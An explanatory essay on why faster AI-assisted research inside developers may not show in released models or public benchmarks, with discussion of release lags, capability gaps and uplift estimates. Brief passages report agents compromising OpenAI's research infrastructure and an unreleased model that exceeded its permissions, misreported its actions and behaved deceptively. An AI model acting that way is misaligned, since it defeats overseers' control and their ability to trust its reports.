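# Why faster research inside AI developers may not show in products or public benchmarks

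## From a faster research task to a public score

AI developers such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) use their own models to help build new ones. Their researchers hand part of their programming, experiments and troubleshooting to agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task over many steps. Both companies report steep rises in the amount of work done this way. The models that outsiders can use and test have kept improving too, but their rate of improvement has changed far less, and it isn't obvious why.

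Reported code output and agent use inside AI developers have grown several-fold, while the main public score has risen at a roughly steady rate. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos increased the number of lines of code going into its shared codebase eightfold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeats this figure but cautions that code output is hard to translate into research productivity. The iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agent use at OpenAI rose from 0.5 workdays per researcher per day earlier in the year to 5.7 by October 2026, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. The usual public yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) into a single score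 per model. As of September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among released models had risen roughly in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

An eightfold rise in code and a rise of 14 points a year are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The puzzle is that code and agent use multiplied within months, while the public index kept rising at roughly the same rate.

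### The stages in between

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer thinks that a change in the training data would make the next model better at mathematics. An agent writes the code to test her idea in an hour, when it would have taken her a day. She spends some of the saved time checking and steering the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

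She then needs compute, meaning time on the company's processors, to run the experiment. If training a small test model takes three days, finishing the code earlier doesn't make the training any shorter. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from agents.

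After an experiment runs, somebody has to decide whether a small improvement is real, whether it would hold up in a much larger model, and whether it deserves more compute. At OpenAI, people still make these decisions. If agents multiply the experiments and the same few people judge the results, the results may wait longer for review. The extra experiments may also test ideas that researchers would earlier have thought too weak to try, in which case each experiment yields less on average.

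Even a solid finding improves nothing until the developer builds it into a core training run, the large run that produces the next main model. That run may be months away. The finding may also overlap with another, so that the two together help less than the sum of their separate gains, or the developer may use it to make a model cheaper rather than more capable. Runs can also stop. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

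At the end of the run, the developer has an internal model, meaning one it has trained and may use in its own work but has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) similarly defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also includes models available to customers, if the developer uses them for sensitive tasks such as AI research. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates models that only the developer has from those that everyone can test.

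This stage also feeds back into the first, because researchers can use the new model to write code before any customer has seen it. This is why Kwon and Casper place internal use upstream of released systems. They add that developers can keep fine-tuning an internal system without scheduled releases or version numbers, so "the best internal model" on a given date may not be well defined.

The release lag is the time between the end of a model's training and its release. The capability gap is the difference in capability, at a given date, between the developer's best internal model and its best released model. Safety tests, the cost of serving a model to millions of people and commercial timing can lengthen the lag, and the developer may release the model only to selected customers. Kwon and Casper point out that customers usually get a system with refusal training, content filters and limits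 on use, while employees may work with a version that has fewer safeguards and far more access to code and infrastructure. A test of the customer version may therefore not show what the internal version can do.

Finally, someone has to test the released model on benchmarks that can detect the improvement. If the previous model already answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly, a much better successor can gain at most three percentage points. An improvement in something that no benchmark covers doesn't raise the score.

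OpenAI warned in September that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its figures for code and agent use. Its later post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups lines of code, experiments and the company's index score as "outputs". The grouping is reasonable, but the three belong to very different stages, and lines of code and experiments can rise a lot while the index score rises modestly.

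### Uplift, pace and level

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three quantities as one.

Uplift is how many times faster a person or team completes given tasks with AI than without it, or how much more they get done. Epoch AI has estimated it from outside OpenAI, using the public code repository of the company's programming agent, Codex. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The method doesn't measure whether the changes mattered.

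The pace of capability progress is how fast a developer's best model improves, in index points a year. The third quantity is the level of the best released model, the only one of the three that outsiders can readily check.

Uplift and pace can differ widely even inside one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had access to internal data, found that the company's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

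An invented developer shows how uplift can rise while the public level stands still.

| | January | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on programming tasks | 2x | 4x | 4x |
| Best model the company has (ECI) | 150 | 157 | 158 |
| Best model customers can use (ECI) | 150 | 150 | 157 |

In January the company has just released its best model. Over the next six months uplift on programming doubles, but experiments still wait for the same processors, so the pace of progress stays at 14 points a year. The company releases nothing, and by July there is a capability gap of 7 points. In August it releases the July model and the public score jumps by 7 points in a day, although nothing about its research changed that day. The pace was steady, but someone who saw only the public score would have seen half a year of stagnation and then a leap, while someone who saw only the uplift figure might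 have concluded that progress had doubled.

### What a point on the ECI means

A single benchmark tracks progress poorly over many years because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models score too high for the benchmark to measure further improvement. The ECI avoids this problem by combining benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's documentation. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, the ECI can compare A and C even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

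The statistical model resembles the ones that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch fits all the values jointly to the whole table of results. Nobody sets the difficulty by hand. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

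On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 (a made-up value), a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model ten points more capable should score 88%, and one twenty points more capable should score 98%. The benchmark is then close to saturation, and another five points of capability add only about one percentage point to the score, which is easily lost in noise. The index therefore has to rely on harder benchmarks to distinguish such models.

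The scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scale is meant to be linear, so a step from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. A slope of 14 points a year means nothing on its own, but a rise in the slope from 14 to 28 would mean that progress had doubled in speed.

Small differences in score may not be reliable. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, scores 162.5 in Epoch AI's table, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range wider than five months of progress at the current trend. The joint fit also changes old scores when new results come in. An older Epoch AI page put the gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, at around 7 points, but in the September 2026 table it is 3. Points from different editions are therefore hard to compare, and the same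 caution applies when comparing OpenAI's 16.4 points a year with Epoch's 14.

The index can also miss, underrate or overrate a model. Epoch only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks. It acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to particular benchmarks.

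### Time horizons

The other common measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

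When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still held, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, making task lengths about seven times as long each year. Steady growth on the ECI, without acceleration, is therefore compatible with very fast growth in what models can do. But the ratio may have changed since the launch. Naam also objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that time horizons are based on tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than the research work people want to draw conclusions about.

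### Scores for models that nobody outside can use

Most public scores cover only released models, because outsiders can't test models they can't access. Epoch's frontier chart places each model at its release date. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also draws on evaluations of public models.

A developer can still choose to publish results before it releases a model. Epoch's data list o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, so the public knew of the model almost four months before they could use it. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before release, as Charnock and colleagues note. OpenAI has published a graph of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text held back from its training (lower is better). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares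 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph includes the company's next internal model, and that perplexity covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out what later training adds.

In all these cases, the developer chooses what to show and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Giving an independent group internal access partly addresses this. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the AECI, for both internal and released models, and it gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, as co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the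 evidence METR had found most informative.

### Four explanations

Four explanations, which do not all exclude one another, could account for steep internal figures beside a steady public index.

- The gains sit in unreleased models. Developers' best internal models are improving faster than the public can see, and the capability gap has widened.
- Other parts of the research process absorb the gains before they improve any model. Code gets written faster, but compute, human judgement or long training runs still set the pace.
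- The gains do reach models, in forms that benchmarks don't score, such as lower cost, greater reliability or skill at work that no test covers.
- Little is hidden. Public results already show nearly all the progress there is, and the internal figures measure activity more than advance.

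## The view that the gains sit in unreleased models

Several observers think that developers are keeping their best models to themselves, and that the public index therefore misses part of their progress.

Delaney and Acharya wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that systems with capabilities "considerably ahead of what the public can access" were increasingly staying inside companies. Every major model spends months there before release, and they thought the gap could widen as models got better at research, until developers might never release some important systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said a growing number of the most capable systems would likely run only inside the companies that built them, "possibly for the entirety of their service period".

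In November 2026, after METR had published its findings on Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote that companies have "unreleased internal models that are more powerful than the public ones", and that one can see progress accelerating only by counting those models. He added, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, that companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That number is offhand, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, or leave them working on a problem for days, and get results that a customer with the same model couldn't afford. Some results that outsiders attribute to a secret model may therefore come from a released model run with much more compute.

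Anthropic's figures give some support to the claim about acceleration. Its technical document for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher, Infobae reports, because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small, and 1.7 is within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the curve than for the size of the estimate. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule out this reading. So Wildeford's "only" is too strong, but the internal models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as one unusually good model.

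### Why a developer would hold a model back

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One question was whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. The answers overlap heavily with the reasons given in the two earlier works.

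Safety testing is the least controversial reason for delaying a release. Testers try to get the model to do harmful things, the developer trains it to refuse, and the testers try again. OpenAI spent six months on this for GPT-4. Staff can use the model in the meantime. Stix and colleagues point out that a company has weaker incentives to make a model safe for its own employees than for customers, who could leave for a competitor.

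A model can also be too dangerous to release even if it works as intended. One that is good at finding software flaws will find them for attackers as readily as for defenders. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms get the model first and fix the flaws it finds. But they warn that a powerful internal model is more attractive to steal, because a thief would otherwise have to wait months for the public release.

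Large models are expensive to serve to customers because they need more computation than smaller ones for every word they produce. A processor that is answering customers also can't run experiments at the same time. Limited compute came up in ten of the 25 interviews. One participant thought that $100,000 worth of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a company would gain more by using the compute for research than by renting it out for $200,000, even though renting it out would double its money.

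A rival can also copy a model through its answers, a method called distillation. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the replies. This can give the rival a good part of the original's ability without paying for the research behind it. The rival needs only an ordinary customer account, so it never has to break into the developer's systems. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts and limit how much each may ask, but it can prevent distillation completely only by not offering the model.

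The developer can also distil its own model, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers. One of the interviewed doctoral students expected companies to keep their large models unreleased and use them to train the cheaper models that they sell. Customers would get part of the improvement at a lower price, while the developer would avoid the cost of serving the large model and the risk that rivals would copy it. The public index would still rise, but by less than the developer's best model had improved.

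Supporters of this view mainly argue that a company can speed up its own research by keeping a model to itself. Delaney and Acharya ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" and mention that Google already had a coding assistant that only its own engineers could use. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour that an AI company employs. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might have the equivalent of tens of millions, and what it could earn by selling access would look small in comparison. Better research would then produce better models, which would do better research, so the leading company's lead would keep growing. They also expect such a company to keep quiet about its progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for the heavy redactions in METR's report,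 saying in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

These reasons affect the public index differently. If safety testing delays every model by six months, the index trails the best internal model by six months but rises just as fast. The gap can hide an acceleration only if it widens. That could happen as models get better at research, because a developer then gains more from being the only one to use them. The danger of misuse could also widen the gap.

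### What the interviewed researchers expected

Of the 25 researchers, 20 gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on whether companies would release research-capable models. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company, or that companies would sell weaker versions and keep the full ones.

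The most common argument for the view that the gains sit in unreleased models was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited compute came up in 10, and worries about security or the spread of the technology came up in 6.

Participants who gave reasons to expect public release mostly talked about money. In ten interviews they said that companies depend on investors and revenue and can't afford to hold back a product while competitors sell theirs. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who thought that researchers overrate secrecy because they think about superintelligence while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Participants in seven interviews expected governments to step in, either gradually through rules on transparency and access or, as one researcher suggested, by sending the FBI. In six interviews, participants mentioned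 differences in business model and culture, since some AI leaders value openness. A researcher at a leading company argued that AI developers know little about most other fields, and so would gain more by selling to experts in those fields than by trying to do everything themselves. A few participants doubted that secrets would last anyway, because employees change jobs, spies get in and rivals make the same discoveries.

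Half here means ten of 20 people, and they were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 agreed, and recruited partly through workshops and papers on self-improving AI. They used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions. Their summary also says that 17 of 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep advanced coding or research systems for themselves, but that higher figure came from a broader question.

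Developments since the interviews offer some evidence for both sides. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as its most powerful model, designed for uses including complex programming and research, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of never selling research tools. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November, so it was under pressure to show revenue. But at that point it also had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

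### Four models that developers held back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Delaney and Acharya wrote that customers would not get this model for months. Field and colleagues, however, describe that model as a version of GPT-5. OpenAI has released several generations of models since, but it is unclear whether the olympiad model was among them. The score was public from the start, so outsiders knew OpenAI had a model with this ability, but they couldn't try it on anything else.

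A year later OpenAI published far more about another mathematics case. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* reports that the company had been training a new internal model, more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August 2026. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the rumours and a "step change in performance of our internal model" led it to try the model on all the problems still open. After about 88 hours, agents running the model produced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the result on 8 September, so the public learned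 of the model eleven days after its training began.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute used, figures on how many problems it had attempted, and versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service that customers can buy. If so, a very large amount of compute can't be the main reason for most of these results, and the model itself must be better.

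OpenAI said then that it was "working to responsibly release the model". On 26 October it announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* (2026) again attributes them to internal models. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) dates the final mathematical proof to 18 October, eight days before the announcement. Outside experts had not yet confirmed the computer science result.

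It is difficult to judge how far this model is ahead of released ones. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the fluid problem for almost a year, making extensive use of Claude and of OpenAI's Codex, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, so experts with such tools were also making progress on the problem, though much more slowly. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. According to N+, OpenAI answered that neither its agents nor its researchers had access to the pair's work before they published it, but did not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped to improve its models. The proofs also do not translate into an index score, so the model may be many points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, or exceptional at mathematics and only a little better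 elsewhere.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. According to AI Engineering Weekly (2026), the model had found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic gave access only to vetted security researchers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This restricted release is much like the buffer that Delaney and Acharya had proposed, although Anthropic did publish the model's test results, as the previous section mentioned.

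OpenAI made the opposite choice that same month, offering a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public and relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judges the model about as capable as Mythos at cyberattacks, if slightly worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. So, at least for cyberattacks, Anthropic's decision kept a comparable model from the public for only a matter of weeks. Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Fable 5 in June.

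Mythos Preview also comes closest to linking a withheld model to faster research. On Anthropic's index, the company's models had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview landed well above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interprets the jump as at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that estimates for Epoch's index put the model roughly on trend. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks programming agents matter more for speeding up AI research. That choice is reasonable for his question, but the apparent acceleration still depends on which skills an index measures.

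OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model exceeded its permissions and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* (2026) adds that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved in some respects, such as shirking tasks less, but had missed the company's very high bar for models it ships to users. OpenAI gave no new release date.

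Other GPT-6.1 models have come out. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models, and a РБК-Україна headline about the release of GPT-6.1 Terra calls it three times cheaper and smarter. Customers thus have parts of the 6.1 generation but not GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that was supposed to lead it. This resembles the arrangement in which a developer keeps a large model internal and uses it to train smaller ones, but it is not evidence that Astra was used to train the others.

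### A gap is not a speedup

All four cases show that a developer had something better than its customers did, for a time and at least at some tasks. But such capability gaps existed before the recent rise in AI-assisted research. Stix and colleagues collected several early examples. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. Agents were not doing a large share of the research at these companies in 2022, so a developer could have a better unreleased model without unusually fast research, and it still can. To show that the gains from faster research sit in unreleased models, one would need to measure the gap at several dates and find it growing.

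Another problem with this view is that the index follows the best released model from any company. If one developer withholds a model and a rival releases an equally good one, the public score still rises. Similarly, GPT-5.5 gave the public most of the cyber ability that Anthropic had withheld. The index would stay down for long only if all the leading developers withheld their best models at the same time. One company's internal models are also not always better than another's public ones. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones do, in which case some outsiders would gain more from AI than OpenAI's own staff.

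Releases can also be delayed or cancelled for reasons unrelated to the speed of research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. More such delays may follow, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

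A cancelled release can hide more progress than a short pause. At 14 index points a year, a model released two weeks late leaves the public about half a point behind, which is too little to notice. If a developer cancels a model and releases its next one three months later, its customers could spend those months about 3.5 points behind where they would have been. A pause in training also delays the internal model, so it can lower the public score without widening the gap between the internal and public models. After a cancelled release, the developer still has a finished model that it may be able to use in its own research.

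## The view that the gains are absorbed before they improve a model

Another view is that faster research has mostly not produced better models for developers to hold back, because the parts of research that have not sped up absorb most of the gain. If so, the best internal model is ahead of the best released one only by the usual few months of testing, and the steady public index is roughly accurate.

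*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues for this view in general terms. It predicts that models will become central to building new models, but that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, because adding agents and compute also adds friction and duplicated work.

### How much a partial speedup is worth

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on programming, and agents make the programming 8 times faster. Programming then takes 6.25 hours and everything else still takes 50, so the researcher finishes the project in 56.25 hours, 1.78 times as fast as before.

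In general, let f be the fraction of the work that speeds up and s the factor by which it does. The unchanged part takes (1 − f) of the original time and the faster part takes f/s, so the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the example, making the agents faster soon adds little, because even if programming took no time, the project would still take 50 hours and S would only be 2. Using agents for more of the work helps far more. An eightfold speedup of 80% of the work makes the whole project 3.3 times as fast, and an eightfold speedup of 90% makes it 4.7 times as fast.

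The formula counts only people's time, and experiments also need processors. Economists often describe such a process with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

rate of progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra labour helps when compute stays the same. If a is 0.4, an illustrative value, doubling the research staff would raise the rate of progress by only 32%, because twice as many people would share the same processors. Staff who work 1.78 times as fast count as 1.78 times as many people, so progress would be 1.78^0.4, or about 1.26, times as fast. An index that used to rise by 14 points a year would now rise by about 17.6.

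That would be very hard to notice within six months. The best model would have gained 8.8 points instead of 7. The extra 1.8 points equal about seven weeks of progress at the old rate, so one late release could cancel them. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, and even after a full year the extra gain would be about half that width.

The calculation also assumes that better research drives all of the progress, but some of it comes from larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gathers separate estimates for the two. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled each year, while the compute in training runs has grown four to five times a year. A tenfold increase in either adds about 15 points to the ECI, so efficiency adds about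 7 points a year and larger runs about 10. The total of 17 is not far from the 14 that Epoch AI observes. Research that goes 1.26 times as fast would raise only the efficiency part, from 7 points to about 9, so the index would gain about two extra points a year, or one in six months. The growth rates are rough, however, and there is little data on training compute after 2024.

The choice of 0.4 has some basis. If a company divides its budget sensibly between staff and processors, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. But nobody has measured the exponent well. The same paper cites an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far researchers can substitute for experiment compute.

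### What eight times as much code is worth

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports the eightfold rise in code at the company. It compares how much code the typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the daily amount in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

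Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code without accounting for their quality. In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service for software developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Claude was much faster, but the company had evidently not considered the work worth that much of anyone's time, and fewer errors for customers do not make the next model more capable.

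Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much research the extra code represents. His simplest model again uses the Cobb-Douglas form, this time to combine code with everything else a researcher produces. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output has risen by a factor M, their total output rises by

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa based the value of β on what people he asked thought was reasonable. He also assumed that AI helps only with code, which biases the result downwards.

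This is well above the 1.78 of the earlier example, though both start from a factor of 8 and assume that coding is half of the work. The results differ because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, in which each project needs a set amount of code and a set amount of thinking. A researcher who finishes the code early moves on to the thinking, so her code output would rise only 1.78 times, and could never more than double, however fast the agents were. But Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code. Kwa infers that they must have found uses for the additional code, such as experiments they would previously have judged too laborious, and that it must be worth something if they choose to spend time on it.

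Kwa then varied how well code can stand in for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time to other tasks, and the agents must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. In one such case, coding becomes 23 times faster and takes up 17% of working time, and the overall uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, a speedup of 4.8 times is enough, because researchers now spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is similar, at 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and he settles on about 2.5.

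This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, which Kwa gives reasons to doubt. Agents may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, the ten developers who could be compared wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the rise in code after this adjustment is 4.4 times and the uplift falls to around 2. People also ask agents for things they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents run and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun.

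His colleague Nate Rush thought that Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of just under 1.6. Commenters on the essay added that much of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but are not research. One commenter said that Kwa assumes people spend their time sensibly and concludes that the extra code is valuable, but someone who doubts that it is so valuable could equally conclude that people are misusing their time. Another, who builds software with agents, said that his team now tests ideas with much less effort but finds good ones about as often as before.

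The objections to the value of the code are persuasive, but they reduce the uplift without removing it. Anthropic concedes the main point and hasn't published the data that would settle it. The table shows how fast an index that used to rise 14 points a year would rise at several levels of uplift, if compute stayed on its old path and faster research sped up all of the progress. The exponent of 0.55 on labour comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Kwa cites.

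| Uplift of research staff | Points a year, exponent 0.4 | Points a year, exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 23.2 |
| 2.83 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 30.0 |

The change would be hard to distinguish from noise for a year or more with Rush's discount, but should have become visible quite soon with the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff claimed. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that the overall pace of its progress was well short of double. Kwa points out that this fits his own estimate, because with Greenblatt's exponent, doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5 among researchers.

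### Speed and value in METR's survey

In self-reports like Anthropic's poll, people usually estimate how much faster they work. In a survey published in May 2026, METR also asked respondents how much more value they create. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days has worked many times faster, but the dashboard may add little value to her project.

The 349 respondents, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, answered between February and April 2026. The median speedup they reported was 3 times. Three differently worded questions about value had medians between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

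METR doubts that even the value figures are right. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had misjudged this badly before. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

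In METR's trial of early 2025, AI slowed developers down, and they overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models now speed developers up, but the size of the speedup is hard to measure because some developers refuse to take part or leave out tasks they don't want to do without AI. The earlier overestimate is still a reason to be cautious about polls. A value gain of 1.4 to 2 times would put the uplift nearer to Rush's figure than to Kwa's, although perhaps few of the respondents work in conditions like those at Anthropic.

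### Where the gains go in ordinary software work

Companies that write ordinary software have used the same agents, and researchers have traced the results further there than inside AI developers.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output with AI. The developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague can review. The researchers checked whether developers were gaming the target, for instance by splitting one change into two. The number of files in each pull request did not shrink, and pull requests rose by only about 9% when the company announced the target. The larger rise began when each developer started to use AI, and pull requests doubled after about nine months of use.

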